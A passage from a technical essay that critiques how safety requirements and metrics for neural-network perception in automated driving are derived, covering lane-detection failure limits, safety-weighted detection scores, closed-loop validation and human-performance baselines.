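The key statistical step is to calculate how often the network may fail on a single frame if the probability of 143 failures in a row must stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. Because neighbouring frames tend to fail together, Shahbeigi and colleagues describe a "conservative exponential growth model" with an initial failure rate and an amplification factor of 1.05, and obtain an upper limit of 0.027.

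They don't print the equation, but one reading reproduces the result. The first frame fails with probability *p*, the second with 1.05*p*, the third with 1.05²*p*, and so on, and the product of all 143 terms must equal 6×10⁻¹⁰:

*p*¹⁴³ · 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6×10⁻¹⁰, so *p* = 0.027

The exponent 10,153 is the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to 142. But the terms pass 1 at the 76th frame, and the last one is about 27, which cannot be a probability. If every term stops growing at 1, the limit rises to about 0.24. The answer depends almost entirely on how failures cluster:

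| Assumption about the 143 frames | Highest failure rate per frame | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Probability grows 5% per frame, up to 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Probability grows 5% per frame, without limit | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| After a failure, the next frame fails with probability 0.95 | 9×10⁻⁷ | 0.9999991 |

The last row is an illustrative case in which failures last 20 frames on average, or a fifth of a second. Worn paint or a low sun could easily disturb a detector for that long. By comparison, the growth model is hardly conservative at the start of a failure, because it raises the probability of a second failed frame only from 0.027 to 0.028.

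Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a failure limit of 0.027, which requires an accuracy of 0.973, but they then adopt 0.889 after balancing it "against architectural mitigations and offline validation results". That allows failures in 11.1% of frames, four times the derived limit. Safeguards would have to neutralise about three-quarters of these failures, and the case study doesn't name or measure any that do. The tracker's extrapolation could help because it bridges short gaps, but it isn't enough on its own because it must stop after 0.94 seconds. The reference to validation results is also worrying, because if developers lower a threshold to match what a network achieved in testing, the threshold no longer constrains the network.

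Shahbeigi and colleagues treat fully systematic failures separately. They say that such failures can persist with certainty, that no probability describes them, and that any reproducible failure in validation means repeating the safety process. The principle is sound but hard to reconcile with a required accuracy of 0.889. A trained network's errors are not random, so every error on a recorded test set is reproducible. A network that just met the requirement would make such an error on one test frame in nine.

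### Recall, precision and a squared error in metres

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive recall and precision from two constraints. Misses and false alarms together may affect at most 0.027 of frames, the limit they had just relaxed for accuracy. At most 0.798 of frames may have no detection, whether or not a marking was there. The second limit is the 94th root of 6×10⁻¹⁰, which assumes that frames are independent, but the first came from a model in which frames are dependent.

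They say that exploring the valid combinations under these constraints gives a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995, but the two constraints alone allow recall as low as 0.88 and precision as low as 0.87. The published thresholds don't enforce the constraints. On a road with markings in every frame, a network that only just meets both thresholds would fail on 9.4% of frames, more than three times the permitted 2.7%. The thresholds also make the accuracy requirement redundant, because any network that meets them has an accuracy of at least 0.906.

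The definition of a false alarm also matters. Shahbeigi and colleagues set a 30 cm threshold to exclude debris and scraps of paint, and describe it as the minimum length of a standard broken lane marking. But dashes on US highways are normally ten feet (three metres) long, so the threshold needs another justification. The researchers expect to refine it through tests.

The position tolerance can greatly change the result. In simulations by Gamerdinger and colleagues, a detector called UFLD had a precision of only 0.42 on one motorway but an average safety score of 0.93 out of 1. Its lines were about 0.30 metres off, too far for the 0.10-metre matching tolerance but close enough for the car to stay in its lane. Another detector, LaneATT, had a recall of 0.77 on a rural road but a safety score of only 0.13. The safety score reflects its designers' views of severity, so it isn't an independent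 measure of safety, but the missing detections behind LaneATT's low score are a real danger. Sato and Chen similarly found in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) that accuracy and F1, a combination of precision and recall, tended to overrate the less robust detectors.

The last requirement limits the position error of correctly detected markings to an average mean squared error (MSE) below 0.66 metres, the same figure as the lateral limit. But MSE here is measured in square metres. Read as 0.66 m², the limit corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is larger than the lateral limit. If the limit was meant for the square root of the MSE, the units would be right, but an average would still be the wrong kind of limit because it allows large errors in a few frames. A network that was 3.5 metres off in one frame out of 20 and perfect in the rest would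 have an MSE of 0.61 m², which meets the 0.66 m² limit. If the bad frames were consecutive, the car could steer out of its lane.

A limit on each frame would be closer to the original requirement. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts a frame as a failure if the average distance between predicted and true lanes exceeds 0.5 metres. A developer could count how many such frames occur in a row. But that definition leaves out frames in which no prediction matches a real lane, so the developer would have to count those as failures too for a safety requirement.

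### The same performance in every partial domain

These thresholds all apply first to one partial operational domain (POD), a subset of the operating domain such as driving in sunshine. Shahbeigi and colleagues arrange the attributes of the operating domain in a tree, with branches for scenery, weather and moving objects. They start with one POD, change an attribute to create the next, for example from sun to rain, and merge the PODs until they cover everything relevant to the network. Each performance requirement lists the PODs in which it must hold. AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately, but here robustness means meeting the same performance requirements in every POD.

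This avoids the problem of choosing an ε that has no meaning on the road. It also prevents a good daytime score from hiding a poor one at night. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much a combined score can hide. They trained a recent object detector on a large set of driving images and measured its recall on people in different conditions:

| Condition | People | Detected | Recall |
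|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.23 |

Herd and colleagues report 0.25 for fog because their method adds a small amount of neutral prior evidence. If the 22 people were independent cases, they are enough to show a problem, because a detector with a recall of 0.65 would find five or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 tries. But 22 is far too few to show that a detector is good, since demonstrating a precision above 0.995 with 95% confidence takes about 600 independent detections with no false ones. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 PODs, so testing every POD to this standard would take more than 600,000 such detections.

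Developers can reduce this number by leaving out attributes that don't affect the network. Shahbeigi and colleagues would include the quality of the road surface and suggest that ambient temperature may not matter. They want machine-learning engineers, safety engineers and domain experts to make these choices together and record what they exclude. If the network is opaque, though, the experts have to guess which attributes affect it. Temperature could affect it through heat shimmer above the road or frost on the windscreen. The procedure lets developers add attributes that turn out to be relevant, but they have to discover them first.

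Mistakes in sorting the data can also hide a weak POD. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy, even a small share noticeably raised the estimated recall in fog, because there were so few real fog results to offset them.

Using the same threshold everywhere doesn't guarantee the same safety either. For lidar detectors that discard uncertain detections, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) measures the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame, averaged over all frames in a condition. Frames with no accepted detections count as zero, so a detector that accepts anything in only 4% of foggy frames meets a 5% limit even if every accepted detection is wrong. A developer would have to check that each metric is still meaningful in each POD, and that errors are no more dangerous there than elsewhere.

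### What tracing a number can establish

Shahbeigi and colleagues link every requirement for the network to a requirement above it and to a paragraph that justifies the step. These links are useful because they let a reader find most of the problems described above. Someone who saw only "accuracy of at least 0.889" in a safety case would have nothing to check. But tracing a number to its source doesn't show that the number is right. The 0.889, for example, is fully traceable to a compromise that is never explained.

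A complete set of links can also rest on false assumptions about the world. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses Zave and Jackson's formula *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*, which means that a specification *S* achieves a requirement *R* only together with the domain assumptions *D*. In the York case, *D* includes the claims that failures become only 5% more likely with each frame and that California test cars fail in the same proportions as this one. If either claim is wrong, the car could still miss its target even if the network meets every threshold.

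*The missing link* uses a stricter method, which bounds the probability of a crash by multiplying three factors: how often a dangerous scenario occurs, how often the detector then makes a harmful sequence of errors, and how often that sequence causes a crash. Each limit follows mathematically from the ones below it, and test evidence enters only at the lowest level, though the method's assumptions can be wrong too. The York chain leaves out the first and third factors, so it treats a lane error beside an empty hard shoulder the same as one beside a lorry.

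Before the case study appeared, Shahbeigi said in the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025) that translating small failure rates in a network into risk for the whole system remained a challenge. The case study is a short conference paper and leaves the full derivations, the specification of PODs, the confidence field and the requirements for data sets to later papers. None of these seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than a year after the conference, so no published calculation yet supports the step from 0.973 to 0.889.

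## Which errors should the measure count?

The thresholds in the lane-keeping case study don't reflect how dangerous an error is, and neither do the usual KPIs for object detection. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. If a scene contains ten cars and the detector misses one, its recall is 0.9 whichever car it missed. Average precision doesn't distinguish the two misses either, because it is also calculated from counts of hits, misses and false alarms.

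Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, simulate a car approaching a junction. Its detector misses one vehicle coming from the left, and the two vehicles collide. Over 28 frames the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93, because the detector finds most of the other objects. Their safety-weighted score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the missed vehicle gets closer. They designed the score to fall in such cases, so the example shows that F1 can stay high despite a dangerous miss, but not that a low safety-weighted score predicts crashes.

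### What experts contribute to the weights

A safety-weighted metric counts some errors more than others. To set the weights, experts need to know how vehicles move and brake and how collisions injure people, much of which they can quantify.

| Basis of the weight | Expert knowledge it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and time to collision | Near and fast-approaching objects are more dangerous | Time to collision ignores a car close ahead at the same speed |
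| Safety distances from driving rules | Reaction times and braking rates | The distance depends heavily on the assumed braking |
| Reachable sets | How quickly vehicles and people can speed up, slow down or turn | Without a map, they include many harmless objects |
| Change in the planner's output | How the vehicle's own software reacts | The result holds for one planner |

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), by Ceccarelli and Montecchi, weights objects by proximity, orientation and relative velocity. It tested nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and the detectors that led the official ranking were often not the best under these weights. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) sums three such scores to give each object a weight, then uses the weights to calculate a "safety-weighted" recall and a "reliability-weighted"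 precision.

If two cars travel at the same speed a few metres apart, the gap isn't closing and the TTC is infinite, although missing the car in front would be dangerous. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal model of safe driving by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, handles this case by defining a minimum gap:

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and *a* is its maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car then brakes at *b*₁ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to *b*₂. If both travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*₁ = 4 m/s² and *b*₂ = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 40 metres. If we instead assume that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or harder, 13 metres is enough. A car 30 metres ahead would therefore count as critical under the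 first braking assumption but not the second.

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy after a given time without exceeding stated acceleration limits. If the reachable sets of two vehicles overlap, a collision is possible, even if neither vehicle is currently heading toward the other.

The remaining approach is to count errors by their effect on the vehicle's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores detections by their effect on a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, and reports that untrained people agreed with this metric significantly more often than with existing ones. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, place hypothetical objects in a scene and check whether the planner's action would change. They use this check to choose which parts of a camera image need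 high-resolution processing, but it could also be used to choose which misses to count. Their braking controller starts to brake when an object requires a deceleration of 1 m/s² and brakes hard at 3.5 m/s². A stationary car 50 metres ahead of a car moving at 8 m/s requires less than 1 m/s², so missing it would not yet change the controller's action.

The errors that should count depend on the planner, so a developer who replaced it would have to recalculate which ones to include. On recordings from Argoverse 2, another public data set, image regions chosen for a controller on a curved path led to the intended action in 97.5% of frames, compared with 94.6% for regions chosen for a controller that assumes a straight path.

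### Measuring errors by the effort to avoid a collision

Kaul and colleagues express each error as the braking or steering it would demand. For a phantom object, meaning a false alarm that the car treats as real, the required deceleration is:

*a* = (Δ*v*)² / (2(*R* − Δ*v*·*t*))

*R* is the distance to the phantom, Δ*v* is the closing speed and *t* is the reaction time. The gap shrinks by Δ*v*·*t* before the car starts to brake, and the car has to lose its closing speed in the remaining distance. If a car moving at 8 m/s detects a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the remaining gap is 25 − 2.4 = 22.6 metres. The car then needs only gentle braking of 8²/(2 × 22.6), or about 1.4 m/s².

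A phantom that lasts is worse than one that flickers, so Kaul and colleagues multiply a phantom's average braking demand by its duration to get a "false speed reduction". In their main example, a tracker reports a phantom roughly 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking demand in any one frame is between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s², but the false speed reduction is 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

This total is useful for ranking phantoms, but it isn't the speed a car would lose. In each frame, the formula uses the recorded speed, as if the car had not yet braked for the phantom. The largest reported total is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. Also, the average includes only frames with some braking demand, but the duration includes every frame. A phantom that demanded 4 m/s² in one of 39 half-second frames and nothing in the others would score 19.5 × 4 = 78 m/s, although braking that hard for half a second would slow the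 car by only 2 m/s.

For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues record the highest braking demand at any moment during the miss, capped at 10 m/s². A peak makes more sense than a sum because a single moment when the car can no longer stop is enough for a crash. For a stationary object, the formula is the same as for a phantom. At 8 m/s, the braking demand is 4.2 m/s² for a missed car 10 metres ahead and 0.7 m/s² for one 50 metres ahead. The measure therefore separates two misses that recall counts equally, even before the lane is taken into account.

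However, the peak comes from a recorded drive in which the miss did not affect how the car was driven. In one Argoverse 2 recording, a detector misses a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The demand peaks at 2.4 m/s², then falls to zero as both vehicles slow down and stop. A car that relied on this detector might not have slowed down. In the example at 8 m/s, a car that failed to detect a real obstacle 25 metres ahead for two more seconds would be 9 metres away and would need 4.8 m/s². If the driver in the recording had instead braked early, the demand might never have risen much above 1.4 m/s², and the miss would count as safe.

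A third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. For one missed lead vehicle, the required braking reached the cap of 10 m/s², but steering clear required only about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a gentle lane change. Steering helps only if the next lane is free, which the calculation doesn't check.

### What the 65% to 93% figure depends on

Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 and report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds. They class a miss as safe below 2 m/s² and critical from 4 m/s², and a phantom detection as safe below 1 m/s and critical from 2.5 m/s. The 65% to 93% range probably refers to the safe level, because by their counts 68% to more than 99% of errors fell below the critical level, depending on the system, data set and kind of error.

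The published numbers are partly inconsistent. Kaul and colleagues class 70% to 84% of the misses on nuScenes as safe, but by their counts at most 79% of the misses fall below the critical level, and every safe miss should be below it.

The figure also depends on a filter that counts an error only if the reachable sets of the car and the object overlap within five seconds. With the chosen limits, each set extends almost 26 metres to either side after five seconds. On nuScenes, the filter keeps 98% of misses and 93% of phantoms, including vehicles on the opposite side of the road. About 90% of the critical missed cars were off the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side.

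Kaul and colleagues also tried a tighter filter, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether their outlines overlap. Like the first filter, it doesn't use a map. On nuScenes, it reduced the number of misses counted as critical from 2,946 to 47, out of 12,656 misses in total, and the number of critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99. The tighter filter can overlook collisions that would happen if somebody turned or changed speed, so the true number could lie between the two results.

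Two test settings affect which errors are recorded. The tests kept every detection with a confidence score of at least 0.1, which produced 36,239 phantom cars but only 3,252 missed cars for one system on nuScenes. A higher cut-off would remove phantoms and add misses. The tests also treated an object as missed if its detected centre was more than 2 metres off, so a car placed 2.1 metres from its true position could count as both a miss and a phantom, even if a planner could tolerate the error.

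The 65% to 93% is therefore not an estimate of how many errors are harmless. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding failures to examine, not for certification, and the scores can help there by capturing differences that error counts miss. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than the system AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer or demanded more braking, and their total false speed reduction was about 50% higher. On Argoverse 2 the order was reversed, so a developer couldn't assume that either system is better in general.

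### Two new scores and an older one

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, use RSS distances to decide which missed objects matter. The paper appeared online in December 2025 but dates from a 2020 conference, so it is a predecessor of *EPSM*. Volk and colleagues predict where each object will be while the car brakes to a stop. If an undetected object comes within its RSS distance, they multiply the score by 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on the likely injury. In one street scene, the detector found five of the nine objects and raised no false alarms, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One missed object was a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score was zero. Volk and colleagues had increased the speeds in the recording to produce the collision.

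*EPSM* replaces the RSS distances, which had performed poorly in crash scenes, with time to collision and the predicted closest approach. It multiplies the criticality calculated from these by the severity of a possible collision. The worst miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary miss, and the second worst four times as much, so one dangerous miss lowers the score sharply even when most detections are correct. *EPSM* then combines the result with a lane detection score. On simulated crashes, average recall was 0.95, while the object safety score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. The detections came from a statistical model of a sensor, not a trained network.

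The newest proposal comes from *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier formulas assume that road users move like cars, but a pedestrian can stop or turn instantly. The new rule therefore draws a zone around each pedestrian and checks whether that zone overlaps the area the car could reach. It flagged only 45% of the pedestrians labelled critical, but that was more than RSS (28%) or TTC (3%). Of the pedestrians it flagged, 96% were labelled critical.

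The researchers also trained a random forest, a standard statistical model, to predict the labels for all road users. The abstract gives an F1 score of 0.96, but the results list 0.936, and the researchers chose the decision threshold on the test data, which tends to inflate the score. One set of labels marks an object as critical if TTC, RSS and a third formula all do, and the other comes from predicted paths and reachable areas. Both sets are a weak reference, because a model that reproduces them has learned the existing rules, including any mistakes in them.

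### Judgement and disagreement

All these scores contain numbers that somebody chose. Volk and colleagues set the factors of 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range into four levels, and avoided stricter factors partly because they would make the score drop too fast. They describe a score between 0.4 and 0.6 as "good, low probability of minor injuries". *EPSM* keeps the range and the injury description but changes "good" to "bad".

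A more serious problem is that the severity model in *EPSM* assumes a pedestrian comes to no harm whenever the probability of serious injury is below 50%, and puts such collisions in its lowest severity band. It calculates this probability with a published formula based on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. For a 40-year-old hit at 30 km/h, the formula gives about 34%, which a safety engineer would be unlikely to accept as harmless.

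The weights therefore still depend on expert judgement, but reviewers can challenge it by changing a braking rate or an injury threshold and recalculating the measure. Unweighted recall also involves a judgement, because it treats all misses as equally bad, and few people would defend that.

A more serious objection is that different metrics classify different objects as relevant. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) applied the metrics to 159 simulated crashes and counted the frames in which each metric flagged the vehicle about to collide. The table also shows how the same metrics performed against the 2026 labels for all road users.

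| Rule | Frames flagged before a crash | Recall against 2026 labels | Precision against 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, thresholds of 1 to 4 s | 17–35% | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| RSS | 17–19% | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Time to accident | 98% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| SACRED (motorway safety distances) | 98% | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The crash test included only pairs of vehicles that collided, so a rule that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The two rules at the bottom score far better on this test, but more than nine in ten of their warnings are wrong against the 2026 labels, which also include harmless objects. The published formula for time to accident uses speeds but not distance, so it can't distinguish a car about to hit from one far away at the same speed. A low score in the crash test isn't necessarily a fault, since some frames come several seconds before the collision.

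### Do the scores predict collisions?

A closed-loop test would answer much of this, because the vehicle acts on the detector's output and those actions change the detector's next input. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system and tested each on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. They then calculated how closely each metric correlated with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

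| Metric | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.653 |

Giving nearby objects more weight helped, which is the best direct evidence for any safety weighting. But plain average precision did almost as well, and the planner-based measures did worst, although they come closest to measuring what the vehicle would do. With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for plain average precision runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the advantage of distance weighting is uncertain. The 16 were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and again at the end, and a half-trained detector is likely to do worse on almost any measure. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and they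 calculated the metrics from the same drives in which the collisions happened, whereas a developer would have to predict collisions from other recordings.

Average precision can rank 16 detectors fairly well because a detector that misses many objects usually misses dangerous ones too. That high correlation across detectors doesn't make it a good requirement for one detector. A developer who has to show that a single detector rarely misses the car ahead needs to know which objects it misses, and average precision doesn't show that.

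Other simulations support the idea behind the weights but don't test a particular score. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights and inserted errors into about half of them. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2 and phantom vehicles by 2.2, which is a reason to set separate limits for the two. The odds were 6.1 times the normal level when an error affected the first vehicle in the crossing traffic, but only 0.24 times when it affected the third, presumably because of how the vehicles were spaced in this scenario.

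Duration also mattered in the same simulations, where permanent errors multiplied the odds by 3.9 and intermittent ones by 2.3. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a simulated highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Peak braking demand reflects duration only indirectly, through how close the object gets before the detector finds it.

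Pham Cong and colleagues tested their planner-guided method in 465 simulated drives. It missed 0.28 required braking episodes per drive, compared with 0.33 when the detector processed the whole image at high resolution. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of drives with the planner-guided method and 1.1% with full high-resolution processing, or about two and five collisions. There were too few collisions to show that missing fewer episodes leads to fewer crashes.

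For complete driving systems, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight planners' scores on recorded data with their results in simulation. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the collision part of the recorded-data score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the simulated driving score. With only eight planners, the lower correlation could easily be due to chance.

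Kaul and colleagues report no closed-loop test of their scores, and neither do the papers on the RSS-based score, *EPSM* and the 2026 labels. A developer could adapt Nascimento and colleagues' method to run one, inserting into a simulator, one at a time, the misses that a score ranks as most and least dangerous and counting the collisions. If the high-ranked misses caused no more collisions than the low-ranked ones, the weights would be wrong for that vehicle.

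## Can human performance stand in for the missing specification?

Safety-weighted scores rely on experts who can choose a braking rate or an injury threshold. No expert can say how much frost a car detector should tolerate, but almost anyone can tell whether a frosted photograph contains a car. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases a requirement on this ability: if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either. People don't have to explain how they recognise a car, because the experimenter only needs to find the point at which they stop recognising one.

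### Outputs that stay fixed and outputs that move

Two years earlier, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, had worked out what such requirements should cover. If a pedestrian moves to the left in an image, the network's box must move by the same amount, while its size and the label "pedestrian" stay the same. Adding noise to the image must not change any of the outputs. No detection may appear or vanish in either case. An output that must move with the input is called "equivariant", and one that must stay fixed is called "invariant".

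They tried this on one street photograph with YOLOv4, a leading detector at the time. According to a formula that predicts which changes people can see, noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was invisible in this photograph, but a variance of 0.001 was enough to make the detector mistake a sign for a traffic light. The detector also found a car it had missed in the clean image, which is an improvement but breaks the same requirement, because the set of detections changed.

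### How much change people tolerate

The 2022 paper deals mainly with changes that people can see but cope with. Pixel differences are a poor measure of these, since brightening a dark photograph helps the viewer and brightening a pale one does not. Hu and colleagues instead use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered image. They define visual change as:

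Δ = 1 − VIF

It runs from 0, when nothing is lost, to 1, when nothing survives, and they set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. The network must then meet two requirements, each up to a limit that comes from people:

- **Correctness:** on altered images with Δ up to the limit, the network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Prediction:** the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal. Testing this takes no labels.

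To find the limits, Hu and colleagues used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to select eight image transformations. For each one, they sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection, and had five people judge every image. They also tested four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, a set of much lower-resolution images. About 2,000 people recruited online looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers set each limit where people's performance first dropped significantly. The table lists some of the results.

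| Transformation | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, prediction | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text has 0.8 and 0.86 instead.)

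These limits are reported to two decimal places but are less exact than that. Nobody saw both versions of an image, so the prediction limit measures whether different people agree rather than whether one person's answer stays the same. The limits also depend on how many people took part. If accuracy dropped from 95% to 93% at some level of frost, a test with 250 judgements at that level would miss the drop more often than not. The limit would then be too high, and the network would have to cope with more frost than people do. The contrast limits on CIFAR-10 seem to show this effect. The experiment detected the fall in accuracy at 0.63 but the change in answers only at 0.86, even though accuracy can't fall unless some answers change.

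### Why all 13 models failed

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet50, a standard network, had an accuracy of 0.9953 on the original images and 0.9908 with Gaussian noise, a loss of 0.0045. The standard deviation of that loss was 0.0061. To pass, the loss plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero:

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

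ResNet50 therefore fails. But with this standard deviation, it would have had to score 0.0100 higher on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. That would be an accuracy of 1.0053, which is impossible. More test images could shrink the standard deviation, but a network unaffected by noise would still pass at most about one time in 20, because its true loss of zero lies exactly on the boundary. The people who set the limits faced the opposite burden of proof, since their performance counted as unaffected until a test showed a drop. A fairer test would allow the network a small stated loss, such as half a percentage point, and require evidence that the true loss is smaller.

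The measured losses are more informative than the verdicts. The six models tested on ImageNet lost 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the seven tested on CIFAR-10 lost 0.8 to 8 points. Accuracy here also counts correct "not car" answers, so the loss in recall on cars could be larger.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the prediction requirement exposes failures that accuracy misses. Their clearest example is a model called RLATAugMixNoJSD, which ranked second of seven on accuracy under JPEG compression but last on keeping its answers unchanged. The published numbers don't support this. The task has only two possible answers, so a model's answer changes only when it is wrong on either the original or the compressed image, but not both. The model was wrong on 0.6% of the originals and 3.4% of the compressed images, so at most 4.0% of its answers can have changed, but the table implies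 6.35%. For a related model, RLAT, at least 4.8% must have changed, but the table implies 2.3%.

### Detection and segmentation

A pedestrian detector has to find people as well as name them. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split detection into locating an object and classifying what has been located. The precision of the whole is the product of the two:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of classifying located objects

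If neither factor falls when frost is added, the product can't fall either, so a detector that meets both partial requirements also meets the overall one. But a detector can meet the overall requirement and still fail a partial one. If locating worsens from 0.90 to 0.85 while classifying improves from 0.80 to 0.90, the product rises from 0.72 to 0.765. Precision also leaves out missed objects, which matter most for the pedestrian network. *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to the paper, deals with this by finding one human limit for precision and one for recall, then using the smaller.

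Splitting detection into locating and classifying can show a developer where a detector is weak. Two detectors had the same average precision for people, 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully they met each requirement, one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for classifying, while the other scored 0.81 for locating and 0.73 for classifying. Experimenters can also reuse the human results for both steps when they move on to segmentation, in which the network outlines each object. This can cut the experiment time by a third. So far the human data for these tasks cover only two transformations, frost and brightness, according to a second supplement, *Human Experiment*.

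### Newer models against people

The 13 classifiers are now outdated. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared 21 models, including the more recent CLIP and DINOv2, with 7,718 people on 14 transformations. They plotted accuracy against visual change for people and for each model, then scored each model by how much of the area under the human curve its own curve covered. A score of 1 means that the model at least matches the average person at every level of change.

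With Gaussian noise, no model scored 1 for accuracy, but three scored 1 for keeping their answers. Those three were also more accurate than people once Δ exceeded 0.85. The gap between models and people was widest for blur. Further training on about 12,000 images raised a standard ResNet50's accuracy score from 0.57 to 0.77 for one kind of blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a model whose training imitated the development of human sight and whose accuracy approximately follows that of people as blur increases.

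By 2025 the best models had caught up with people on at least one hard test. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that models were unlikely to have met in training, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, against 19 people in a laboratory. The best model for each distortion was roughly level with the best person on three distortions and far ahead on the other three. Because the best model was chosen separately each time, this doesn't show that any single network matches people on all six. But human performance is now within reach, so a developer who meets a human baseline may have shown less than the 2022 results suggested.

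A model can also match human accuracy while failing on different images. Li and colleagues measured how far model and human errors coincided, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and found values from 0 to 0.4. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared errors at matched levels of difficulty for people. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, were the most consistently human-like, but no model came close to the level of agreement among people.

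This weakens the 2022 requirement, which compares averages although the paper's title is about every image that a person can see. A network could miss a car that is obvious to everyone, make up for it on an image that most people get wrong, and still pass. A developer could catch such misses by separately testing the altered images that nearly all participants judged correctly and examining each of the network's errors.

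### What a human baseline leaves out

As with local robustness, a uniformly poor network can pass, because the requirement compares it only with itself. In Hu and colleagues' example, ResNet50 recognises one of three photographs of cars and a third of the brightened versions, so it meets the correctness requirement with an accuracy of 33%. It fails the prediction requirement, but a network that always answered "not car" would meet both. The 2020 paper lists performance requirements separately from robustness requirements, so a developer could address this problem by adding a minimum recall. Shen and colleagues' score also avoids it, by comparing the network directly with people.

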